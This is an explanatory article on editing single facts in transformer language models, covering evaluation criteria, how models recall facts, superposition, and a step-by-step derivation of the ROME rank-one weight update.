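# Editing single facts in language models without damaging other abilities, and whether it requires decomposing the network

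## What it means to edit one fact in a language model

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, means changing a single fact that a trained language model reproduces, without retraining the model or disturbing its other facts and skills. A language model is a neural network that continues text, and it picks up facts in training because they help it predict the next word. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", GPT-J, a model with six billion adjustable numbers, should continue with "Paris". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed a small set of those numbers with a method they call ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and the model then continued as if the tower stood in Rome. They deliberately inserted a false claim because the model might already have assigned some probability to a true one, which would have made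 the edit look easier than it was.

Some consequences of moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome are clear. The model should also answer "Rome" when a question about the tower's location is reworded, and its directions from Berlin should lead to Italy. Meng and colleagues report that the edited GPT-J handled a prompt about travel from Berlin in this way, and that it suggested places in Rome when asked for sights near the tower. The edit should clearly not change where the Louvre is or which city is the capital of France, and the model should write as fluently as before.

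Many questions fall between these, and nobody has settled how an edit should affect them. For example, it is unclear what "the famous tower in Paris" refers to after the edit, or whether Gustave Eiffel worked in Italy. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that such gaps are normal, because a single sentence rarely fixes what else would have to be true. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, several new addresses would be about equally plausible. An instruction like "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without the source, evidence or conversation that a person would use to decide how much else to revise. So an edited model may change its answers to these questions or keep them, and often there is no agreed standard for marking either choice wrong.

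The actual edit was less consistent than the Berlin example suggests. *But is it really in Rome* (Thibodeau, 2022) found that it took effect only when the prompt contained the tower's name. Without the name, the model still produced the Colosseum for a prompt about Rome and the Eiffel Tower for a prompt about Paris.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-J is a transformer, as are nearly all large language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Meng and colleagues write one step of it as

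$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the contribution of attention and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the contribution of the MLP layer (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron).

Attention moves information between positions. In GPT-style models it moves it only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last word of the prompt can receive information about the Eiffel Tower, while the position of "Tower" receives nothing from the words that follow it. The MLP layer, by contrast, processes every position separately. In its simplest form it computes

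$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\, f(W_{\text{up}}\, x)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{up}}$ maps the incoming vector $x$ to a (usually longer) vector, $f$ is a nonlinear function, and $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the result back to a vector the size of the residual stream. Many newer models also use a third matrix. ROME changes only the output matrix $W_{\text{down}}$, in a single layer.

After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model then converts these scores into next-token probabilities. "The model's answer" usually means the most probable token, or the text the model generates token by token.

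A language model's weights are the numbers in its matrices, which are set by training and stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the vectors it computes anew for each prompt. Overwriting an activation affects only one run of the model, while changing a weight affects every run that uses it. This lasting effect makes editing weights appealing but also dangerous, because the matrix that holds something about the Eiffel Tower also helps process every other token.

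### Fact triples and edits

Most work on editing represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). An edit replaces the object and keeps the subject and relation. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) writes this as $e = (s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$, for example (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris → Rome).

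The triple is the researcher's notation, and the network may not contain a matching unit. To test whether a model has the fact, a researcher turns the subject and relation into a prompt and checks whether the continuation matches the object. Triples also suit some kinds of knowledge better than others. Meng and colleagues note that they did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical beliefs, and that each of their edits works in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

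Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, give the usual formal statement of what an edit should achieve. Let $f_\theta$ be the original model, $f_{\theta_e}$ the edited one, $x_e$ the prompt used for the edit and $y_e$ the new answer. Then

$$f_{\theta_e}(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \text{ is in scope} \\ f_\theta(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is out of scope} \end{cases}$$

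The in-scope prompts are $x_e$ and those closely related to it, and the out-of-scope prompts are the unrelated ones. The formula has only these two cases, so it doesn't cover the unsettled consequences that Hase and colleagues describe. Anyone who builds a test has to decide whether each prompt is in scope, or leave out the ones that are hard to classify.

### Reliability, generality, locality and capability loss

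Reliability is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. For the Eiffel Tower edit, the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", and the answer should be "Rome". Some scoring rules are more lenient. Meng and colleagues, for example, count an edit on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false facts, as a success if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if another word is more probable than both.

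Generality is how often the edited model also gives the new answer when the question is reworded, for example as "In which city does the Eiffel Tower stand?" It distinguishes a model that has changed the fact from one that has only memorised a sentence. Researchers differ on which questions it should cover. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes questions whose answers depend logically on the new fact, while Yao and colleagues score those separately, as portability.

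Locality is the degree to which an edit leaves answers about unrelated facts unchanged. For the tower edit, a suitable test is "The Louvre is located in the city of", which the model should complete with "Paris" before and after. The standard formula compares the edited model with the original model, not with the truth, so an edit should leave unrelated mistakes as they were. For example, GPT-2 XL wrongly described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. When Meng and colleagues edited it to make Pierre Curie's field medicine, two rival editing methods also caused it to describe Millikan as a medical scientist. With ROME, it still described him as an astronomer, which is the right result because the edit concerned only Curie.

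The score depends heavily on the choice of unrelated facts. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL to insert facts, accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated questions fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact, they tested subjects that share the edited fact's original object, as the Louvre shares Paris with the Eiffel Tower. The model preferred the correct object on 78.1% of these prompts before editing and 40.4% after.

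Capability loss is a fall in general abilities such as reasoning, coding or fluent writing. After the tower edit, for example, the model should write a working Python function that reverses a list as often as it did before. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) tests four such general tasks before and after editing, including open-domain question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Even one edit can cause capability loss. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used ROME to change China's location to Antarctica in GPT-2 XL, and the edit raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, about fifty-fold. They chose this edit because earlier work had identified the type of prompt that causes such collapses, so it is not typical.

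A method can score well on some of these measures and poorly on others. *KLOD* (2026) describes a method designed to protect locality. After 3,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, the method scores 99.70 for reliability but 44.75 for locality. Two competing methods score below 2 for locality on the same test.

The names for these criteria vary between papers. Meng and colleagues call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity". Benz and colleagues also say "specificity", but use "locality" to mean that the edit changes only a small part of the weights. The criteria have changed little since 2023. *ROSE* (2026) applies the same three to models that take images, where a test of generality can alter the picture as well as the wording.

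### KL divergence

Locality in its usual form looks only at the model's final answer, and so misses smaller shifts. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the whole list of next-token probabilities. If $P$ is the original model's distribution for some prompt and $P'$ the edited model's, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P' \,\|\, P) = \sum_{x} P'(x)\,\log \frac{P'(x)}{P(x)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $x$ in the vocabulary. In words: for each token, take the logarithm of how many times more probable the edit has made it, and average these logarithms, weighting each by the token's probability in the edited model. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

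Suppose the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Rome" 0.1 for the Louvre prompt, and the tower edit changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The top answer is still "Paris", so the locality test records no change. But the KL divergence is $0.6 \log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 \log(0.4/0.1) \approx 0.31$ with natural logarithms, which shows that the edit affected this prompt too. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.23, so a KL figure is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the direction.

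KL divergence can also limit unwanted changes during an edit. Meng and colleagues include it in the quantity that ROME minimises, computed on a prompt of the form "The Eiffel Tower is a". This is meant to keep the model describing the Eiffel Tower as a tower when the edit changes the city it is in.

### Unlearning, fine-tuning, steering and prompting

Several other techniques change what a model outputs, and the boundaries between them and editing are not entirely clean.

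Unlearning removes knowledge or a capability without replacing it. A model that had unlearned the Eiffel Tower's location would no longer place it in Paris, but it would not have to name any particular wrong city. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) treat unlearning as part of the broader aim of editing, and they consider editing harder. That seems right, since an editor has to remove the old answer and also make a specific new one appear wherever it belongs.

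Ordinary fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples, usually with no constraint on what else changes. Editing differs mainly in its goal, and some editing methods are constrained forms of fine-tuning. A comparison by Yao and colleagues on GPT-J shows how much the constraint matters. Fine-tuning at the layer that ROME edits gave 99.90% reliability and 97.53% generality on CounterFact, but only 1.02% locality, meaning that almost every answer that should have stayed the same changed. ROME's locality on the same test was 93.61%.

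Activation steering adds a fixed vector representing a concept to the model's activations while it runs. The weights do not change, so the original behaviour returns when the operator stops adding the vector. Steering usually pushes a model towards a theme or manner of response, which is less specific than changing the object for one subject and one relation.

The simplest option is to put the new fact in the prompt. This needs no access to the weights, so it works on models that a company offers only as a service. Retrieval scales this up by using a search system to find relevant documents and add them to the prompt. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) counts retrieval as a kind of knowledge editing and reserves "model editing" for changes to the weights. Wang, Zhu and colleagues exclude retrieval because the model's own knowledge does not change.

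Leaving the weights alone does not guarantee locality. Yao and colleagues tested a method that puts the new fact and some worked examples before each question. On GPT-J and CounterFact, it reached 99.61% reliability but only 35.57% locality, because the added text also influenced unrelated answers. Including examples of neighbouring facts that should not change can help. Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained a system to choose the mix of examples, and on the small model Llama-3.2-3B it kept 63.4% of neighbouring facts intact, against 41.0% for the strongest earlier system of its type. But too many examples of unchanged facts can make the edit itself fail.

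### Why anyone wants precise edits

The everyday reason to edit a model is that facts go out of date. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) gives the example of Mexico's presidency. A model trained before Claudia Sheinbaum took office will name her predecessor, and retraining a large model just to correct one name is excessive. Models also contain plain errors, like the one about Millikan. In both cases, stating the correct fact in the prompt may be enough, and for a fact that changes every week, this is probably better than editing the model.

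The case for changing the weights is stronger when the model shouldn't contain the knowledge at all. Sharkey and colleagues list private data, copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, as targets for removal. A corrective sentence in the prompt doesn't remove a home address from weights that anyone can download. Meng and colleagues warn that someone could also use tools for editing weights to plant misinformation or bias in a model.

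Researchers also edit facts to test explanations of how a network stores them. This was the main motive behind ROME, which was not intended as a practical way to maintain large models. If an explanation correctly identifies where a fact is stored, a researcher should be able to replace the fact there and see the new one generalise while related facts stay unchanged.

Because of this link between editing and explanation, Sharkey and colleagues suggest that progress may depend on better ways to decompose a network into simpler parts that people can study and change separately. They acknowledge that this may not work, since the mechanisms behind different pieces of knowledge could be large and overlapping. Can anyone change one fact in a language model and nothing else, and must they decompose the network first?

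## How a language model represents and recalls a fact

The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" doesn't contain the word "Paris", so the model must get it from its weights. Researchers first looked for the source in the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that an MLP layer works like a memory with thousands of entries, each made up of a key and a value. The idea comes from writing the layer's formula as a sum over its neurons, the individual entries of its longer middle vector. Leaving out a constant term, this gives

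$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

where $d_m$ is the number of neurons, $k_i$ is row $i$ of $W_{\text{up}}$ and $v_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. The dot product $k_i \cdot x$ measures how well the incoming vector matches key $i$, and $f$ turns the match into a coefficient. A common choice for $f$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so keys that match badly contribute nothing. If only neurons 2 and 7 match, with coefficients 1.5 and 0.2, the layer adds $1.5\,v_2 + 0.2\,v_7$ to the residual stream. In models with a third matrix, each coefficient is the product of two such matches, but the output is still a weighted sum of value vectors.

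Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied what the keys respond to by sampling 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They collected the 25 training passages that matched each key most strongly, and graduate students looked for patterns in them, finding at least one for every key. Keys in lower layers mostly responded to wording and those in upper layers to topics. For example, a key in the first layer matched passages ending in "substitutes", and a key in the last layer matched passages about television shows.

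But the students found 3.6 patterns per key on average. One key matched both passages ending in "press" and passages about the news media. Rewriting that neuron's value vector to change what the model writes about journalism would also change what it writes after "players to press".

The evidence about the values was weaker. The researchers multiplied each value vector by the unembedding matrix to find its highest-scoring token, then compared that token with the word that followed in the key's best-matching passage. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, and the match rate reached only about 3.5% in the upper ones. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but still so low that few value vectors can simply encode the next word.

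A single entry rarely determines the output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every one of its value vectors. So there is usually no single entry to find and overwrite.

The per-neuron view is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same weighted sum and compares it with sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for splitting activations into parts. But editing research often uses "key" and "value" differently. Benz and colleagues explain that "key" can also mean the entire vector of coefficients, $f(W_{\text{up}}\,x)$, and "value" the vector that $W_{\text{down}}$ returns for it. A layer then has infinitely many possible keys instead of one per neuron. ROME uses this second meaning,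 so it doesn't need a neuron dedicated to the Eiffel Tower. From here on, "key" and "value" have the second meaning unless the text refers to single neurons.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) made the more specific claim that each fact depends on a small set of MLP neurons. They worked with BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to a correct answer. Suppressing the neurons they identified for a fact made the correct answer less probable, and amplifying them made it more probable. They called these neurons "knowledge neurons" and tried to edit facts by changing them.

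Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* and concluded that it is an oversimplification at best. They showed that the same methods also find and edit neurons for things that aren't facts about the world, such as the grammatical agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. In their view, MLP weights hold complex patterns that affect which word comes next, and some of these patterns happen to look like facts.

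This criticism seems right about the word "knowledge", but the word wouldn't matter much for editing if changing a pattern reliably changed the fact and nothing else. The larger problem for knowledge neurons is the earlier finding that hundreds of neurons are active at once and that their combined output differs from what any of them would promote alone, so a neuron can influence an answer without containing it.

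### The recall pathway

The key-value memory account covers a single layer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced recall through the whole network. For GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts each, keeping only those the model completed correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They describe recall in three steps.

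**Enrichment of the subject.** As the prompt passes through the early layers, the vector at the subject's last token ("Music") picks up many of the subject's attributes. To see them, the researchers took this vector partway through the network, multiplied it by the unembedding matrix and listed the highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". They also measured what share of the top 50 tokens, leaving out common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's initial token vectors scored only 4.1% in GPT-2, so most of this information came from later computation. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at the subject's last token cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

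Information about **the relation**, carried by the words "is owned by", moves to the final position, where the model will produce its answer. The researchers found this by blocking attention from the final position to the other words, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by 35% to 45%, and the layers where this mattered came before those where blocking attention to the subject mattered.

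In the middle and upper layers, attention at the final position draws on the enriched subject vector and picks out the attribute that fits the relation. Blocking attention to the subject in these layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2, the final answer was the top token in at least one attention layer's output, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers at the final position. The answer seldom ranked near the top of the subject vector beforehand (about 1,000th on average), so attention was selecting it from many candidates.

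These three steps explain some of the behaviour of edited models. Because attention at each token draws only on that token and earlier ones, the vector at "Tower" is the same whichever relation follows it. This vector holds everything the model has retrieved about the tower, so the model also uses it to answer questions about the tower's height or architect. Changing what an MLP layer adds at that position therefore affects all these answers, unless later layers don't use the change. The steps also fit Thibodeau's finding that the Rome edit worked only when the prompt contained the tower's name, since without the name there is no subject vector for the edited weights to change.

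Attention layers also store some of the knowledge. Geva, Bastings and colleagues examined the weights of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. In cases where attention extracted the answer, they found a head whose weights linked the subject to that answer 30.2% of the time in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. Editing only the MLP layers leaves these links in place.

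Their measurements are limited because the unembedding matrix gives only a rough reading of vectors in the early layers, and blocking can miss information that moved between positions earlier. The larger uncertainty is whether other models work the same way. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP layers in GPT-type models, but finds that models based on the Qwen architecture depend more on attention.

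Diffusion language models depart further from the pathway. They fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, and their attention draws on words both before and after each position. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found that in LLaDA-8B, which has eight billion parameters, the first attention layer already mixes the wording of the relation into the subject's vector. The early MLP layers then use this mixture to look up the fact. The subject vector in such a model therefore varies with both the question and its wording, so an edit fitted to one sentence may miss its paraphrases, even though a question-specific vector might seem to make narrow edits easier.

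### Relations as linear maps

If the subject vector contains many attributes, how does the model turn it into one answer? For some relations, a single matrix does almost the same job as the many layers in between. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated the path from the subject vector $s$ to the final vector that produces the answer by

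$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta\, W_r\, s + b_r$$

where LRE stands for linear relational embedding. The matrix $W_r$ belongs to one relation, such as "plays the instrument", and applies to every subject. To obtain it, the researchers took the derivative of the model's final vector with respect to the subject vector, which shows how a small change in one affects the other, and averaged it over eight examples. The vector $b_r$ comes from the same examples. The number $\beta$ corrects for the fact that the averaged derivative underestimates how strongly the output responds.

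They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. For 48% of the relations, the formula gave the same next token as the full model for most subjects. It failed badly on others. For company chief executives, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named 69 chief executives correctly. The formula tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, perhaps because so many answers are possible.

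A match between the formula and the model could be a coincidence, so the researchers also ran the formula backwards. Suppose the model's final vector for Miles Davis is $o$, which gives "trumpet", and the vector that gives "guitar" is $o'$. Setting $\beta = 1$, the change needed in the subject vector is

$$\Delta s = W_r^{-1}(o' - o)$$

In practice, the inverse was approximate and ignored the matrix's weakest directions. Adding $\Delta s$ to the vector for Miles Davis, which changes an activation and not the weights, should make the model answer "guitar". For almost all relations, this edit worked more often than the forward prediction did.

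Another of their experiments shows that a model can give one answer while its vector for the subject still encodes another. They stated a falsehood twice in the prompt, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. Over 11,891 such prompts, the true answer was the model's first choice only 2% of the time. When they applied the linear map for the relation to the subject's vector, the true answer was the first choice 54% of the time. An edit might likewise change the model's answer while the subject's vector still encodes the old one.

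Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the basic test on OLMo-3-7B and found the same spread. The formula matched the model on 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They argue that the difference lies mostly in the subject's vector. To test this, they built a readout of what the model is ready to write after the neutral prompt "X is known for", using no information about the relation being tested. The linear formula worked better for relations where the readout ranked the model's answer higher, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. The association also held in six other models.

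When OLMo wrote freely about a city, its text mentioned the right country 96% of the time. When it wrote about a person, it mentioned the father 11% of the time. A country therefore seems to be a prominent part of how the model represents a city, while a father is a minor part of how it represents a person. But the correlation has exceptions. For example, the formula predicts the gender of a first name well even though the readout ranks gender low, probably because there are only two possible answers. Some matches are also less impressive than they look, because the test checks only the first token of an answer. For 54 of the 91 people in the set on universities, that token was "University".

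For someone editing a model, this suggests that two facts about the same subject can differ in how easy they are to reach, even when the model answers both correctly. A separate test would be needed to establish whether prominent facts are easier to edit.

### Several mechanisms add up to one answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues describe attention as picking the right attribute from the subject vector. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8B. Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is roughly linear, they could calculate how much each attention head and MLP layer directly added to any token's score.

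Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads attend mainly to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Chughtai and colleagues call these subject heads. Relation heads attend mainly to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the final position also raise the scores of many countries. If the subject heads add 2 points each to "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 points each to "Italy" and "Spain", each group alone produces a tie, but together they give "Italy" 4 points and the other two answers 2 each.

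The subject heads often contribute irrelevant attributes. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". This does little harm in normal use because the heads that promote countries do not also raise that score.

Suppose someone wants to edit the model so that it places the Colosseum in Spain. The relation heads already support "Spain", but they give the same support in every question about a country, so changing them would be a poor way to edit a fact about one building. The edit has to change the subject-specific part, and several heads may contribute to it. If the edit makes "Spain" the top answer by adding a large contribution but leaves the old ones for "Italy" in place, the model may pass the reliability test and still answer "Italy" when the prompt changes slightly.

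Additive recall also offers a partial reason why edits work in only one direction. A mechanism that enriches "Colosseum" and extracts "Italy" does not help the model get from a description of Italy to the Colosseum. Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation indirect. Their dataset was small and handwritten. They counted the model as correct if the right answer was among its top ten tokens, though the right answer usually ranked first.

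### Superposition

One neuron responded to both the verb "press" and the news media, and such overlaps are common. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share directions.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and has to represent three features: that a text is about Paris, about Rome or about Berlin. The best it can do is to spread the directions evenly around a circle:

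$$p = (1,\ 0), \quad r = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad b = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with each of the others it is −0.5. If the text is only about Paris, the layer's vector is $p$, and the three readings are 1 for Paris, −0.5 for Rome and −0.5 for Berlin. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so only the Paris reading remains. If the text is about both Paris and Rome, the vector is $p + r = (0.5,\ 0.87)$, and the readings for Paris and Rome are only 0.5 each. The scheme works well as long as few features are active at once.

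Suppose a weight matrix $W$ takes this vector as input, and an editor wants to change its output for Paris by a vector $u$. The natural change is to add $up^\top$ to $W$, but this also shifts the outputs for Rome and Berlin by $-0.5u$ each. Choosing a different direction doesn't avoid the problem, because the three directions sum to zero. This means $Wp = -Wr - Wb$, so any change to $W$ that preserves the outputs for Rome and Berlin also preserves the output for Paris.

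Real models have thousands of dimensions, and most pairs of directions overlap far less than these, so an edit may disturb each unrelated feature only slightly. But it may disturb very many features, and the small disturbances accumulate over thousands of edits.

Superposition also affects the connections between features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) gives a clear example in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. After the token "IN", the strongest direct connection to any output token was to "utions", although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data. The connection only made predictions worse, and other parts of the network normally outweighed it. It existed because thousands of tokens and features had to share a residual stream with 256 dimensions.

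The researchers rewrote the model as about 331 million explicit connections between tokens, positions and features. Deleting the 70% with the least effect barely worsened the model's predictions, but the connections that helped still appeared to outnumber the original model's parameters. Each parameter must therefore take part in many useful connections, at least in this description of the network. It is unknown whether the proportions are similar in a large model.

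### Redundancy and self-repair

Recalling a fact can also depend on several layers together. Guo and colleagues measured this in LLaDA-8B with causal tracing, which hides the subject and then restores parts of the network's original state to see which bring back the right answer. A part scores 0 if restoring it has no effect and 1 if it fully recovers the answer. No single MLP layer scored above about 0.03, but MLP layers 1 to 8 together scored 0.78, and adding the first attention layer raised this to 0.94.

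Networks can also compensate for damage while they run. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that removing one attention layer caused a later layer to make up for part of the loss. This effect, called self-repair, involves no retraining, because the later layer is only responding to a different input. A part may therefore be important even if removing it changes little. Similarly, if an edit weakens the old answer in one layer, later layers may partly restore it.

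### What this means for an edit

Superposition and redundancy create a tradeoff in how much of the network to edit. Changing a few weights in one layer limits the damage to other facts, but may leave other contributions to the old answer intact. Changing many layers reaches more of those contributions, but also alters more weights that other facts share.

One way around this is to leave the old contributions alone and overpower them. Benz and colleagues describe what looks like an example. Unedited, GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". When they read its residual stream with the unembedding matrix, the first sign of this answer appeared at layer 39 of 48, and "South" became the top token at layer 42. They then used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany. The edited model answered "Germany", which was already the top token at layer 24. If the edit had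 simply replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one, though this is only one fact in one old model.

The newer studies support the general picture of enriched subject vectors and widely shared weights, but suggest that its details depend more on the architecture. They don't test this picture on much larger models. OLMo-3-7B and LLaDA-8B are only slightly larger than GPT-J, and the largest commercial models may divide fact recall between attention and MLP layers in yet another way.

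## Rewriting a fact with a rank-one change to one weight matrix

ROME changes the output matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ (from here on, $W$) of one MLP layer, which maps each key $k$ to a value $Wk$. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it finds the key that enters $W$ when the model processes the tower's name, searches for a value that would make the model output "Rome", and then changes $W$ so that it maps this key to that value. Meng and colleagues edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, a layer they chose with the help of causal tracing.

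### Finding the key

The key $k_*$ is the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the subject, here "Tower". In GPT-2 XL it has 6,400 entries, one for each neuron in the layer. Its exact content depends on the words before the subject, so ROME averages over several contexts:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject's name, $x_j$ is a short text generated by the model, and $k(x_j + s)$ is the input vector to $W$ at the last token of $x_j$ followed by $s$. The implementation uses 20 such texts, ten with 5 tokens each and ten with 10. Leaving them out lowered ROME's overall score on GPT-2 XL from 89.2 to 86.1, while adding longer texts made almost no difference.

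The words "is located in the city of" come after the subject, so they don't affect $k_*$. The key therefore identifies the Eiffel Tower but not its location, and the value must encode everything specific to the edit.

### Finding the value

To find the value $v_*$, ROME runs the model on the edit prompt but replaces the MLP layer's output at "Tower" with a trial vector $z$. It then adjusts $z$ by gradient descent, in at most 20 steps, to minimise

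$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \mu\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

where $P$ gives the original model's probabilities and $P_z$ gives them with $z$ in place. The first term is small when the model predicts the new object $o^*$ ("Rome") after the edit prompt $p$, whatever text comes before it. The second is the KL penalty on the prompt $p'$, "The Eiffel Tower is a", and $\mu$ sets its weight. No weights change during this search, and the best $z$ becomes $v_*$.

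The penalty doesn't always work. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to state that Microsoft developed the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model sometimes no longer described it as a game, and in one generated text it described it as a standard for Microsoft Office. The larger GPT-J still described it as a game after the same edit.

The search also accepts any vector that produces "Rome", even if it differs from whatever the model uses to place the Colosseum there. $\mathcal{L}$ has no term for the old answer, so the search makes "Paris" less likely only by raising the probability of "Rome".

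### Inserting the pair

Many matrices would map $k_*$ to $v_*$. ROME picks the one that fits the pairs already in $W$ as well as possible. Let the columns of a matrix $K$ be the keys that ordinary text produces, and the columns of $V$ the values that belong to them. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already chosen $W$ to minimise the squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

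$$W K K^\top = V K^\top$$

The new matrix $W'$ should minimise the same error, but under the constraint $W'k_* = v_*$. The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier, in this case a vector $\Lambda$, which adds the constraint to the quantity being minimised:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|W'K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^\top (W'k_* - v_*)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives

$$W' K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

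Subtracting the first equation from this one removes $V$. With $C = KK^\top$, what remains is $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Since $C$ is symmetric, multiplying by its inverse gives

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

The constraint fixes $\Lambda$. Applying $W'$ to $k_*$ must give $v_*$, so $Wk_* + \Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*) = v_*$. Writing $r = v_* - Wk_*$ and solving for $\Lambda$ leads to the ROME update:

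$$W' = W + \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The vector $r$ is the difference between $v_*$, the output the matrix should return for the subject, and the output it returns now. The update changes the matrix's outputs in the direction of $r$. If the matrix already returned $v_*$, $r$ would be zero and the update would change nothing.

For any incoming key, the update adds $r$ in proportion to the key's dot product with $C^{-1}k_*$. The matrix $C$ measures how large ordinary keys tend to be along each direction, and multiplying by its inverse makes the update less sensitive to directions where they are large. Suppose $k_* = (1, 1)$, but ordinary keys lie mostly along the first coordinate, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, and the update responds four times as strongly to the second coordinate as to the first.

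The denominator is a single number. It scales the update so that $k_*$ itself receives exactly one copy of $r$.

The added matrix has rank one because each of its columns is a multiple of $r$. In GPT-2 XL, this update can alter all of the about 10.2 million entries in $W$, but 8,000 numbers (1,600 for $r$ and 6,400 for the read direction) determine the whole change.

Nobody has a list of the keys that a model stored during training, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys that GPT-2 XL produced while processing Wikipedia text. They used keys from all tokens, not only from the names of subjects. They computed $C$ once and reused it for each edit, which then took about two seconds.

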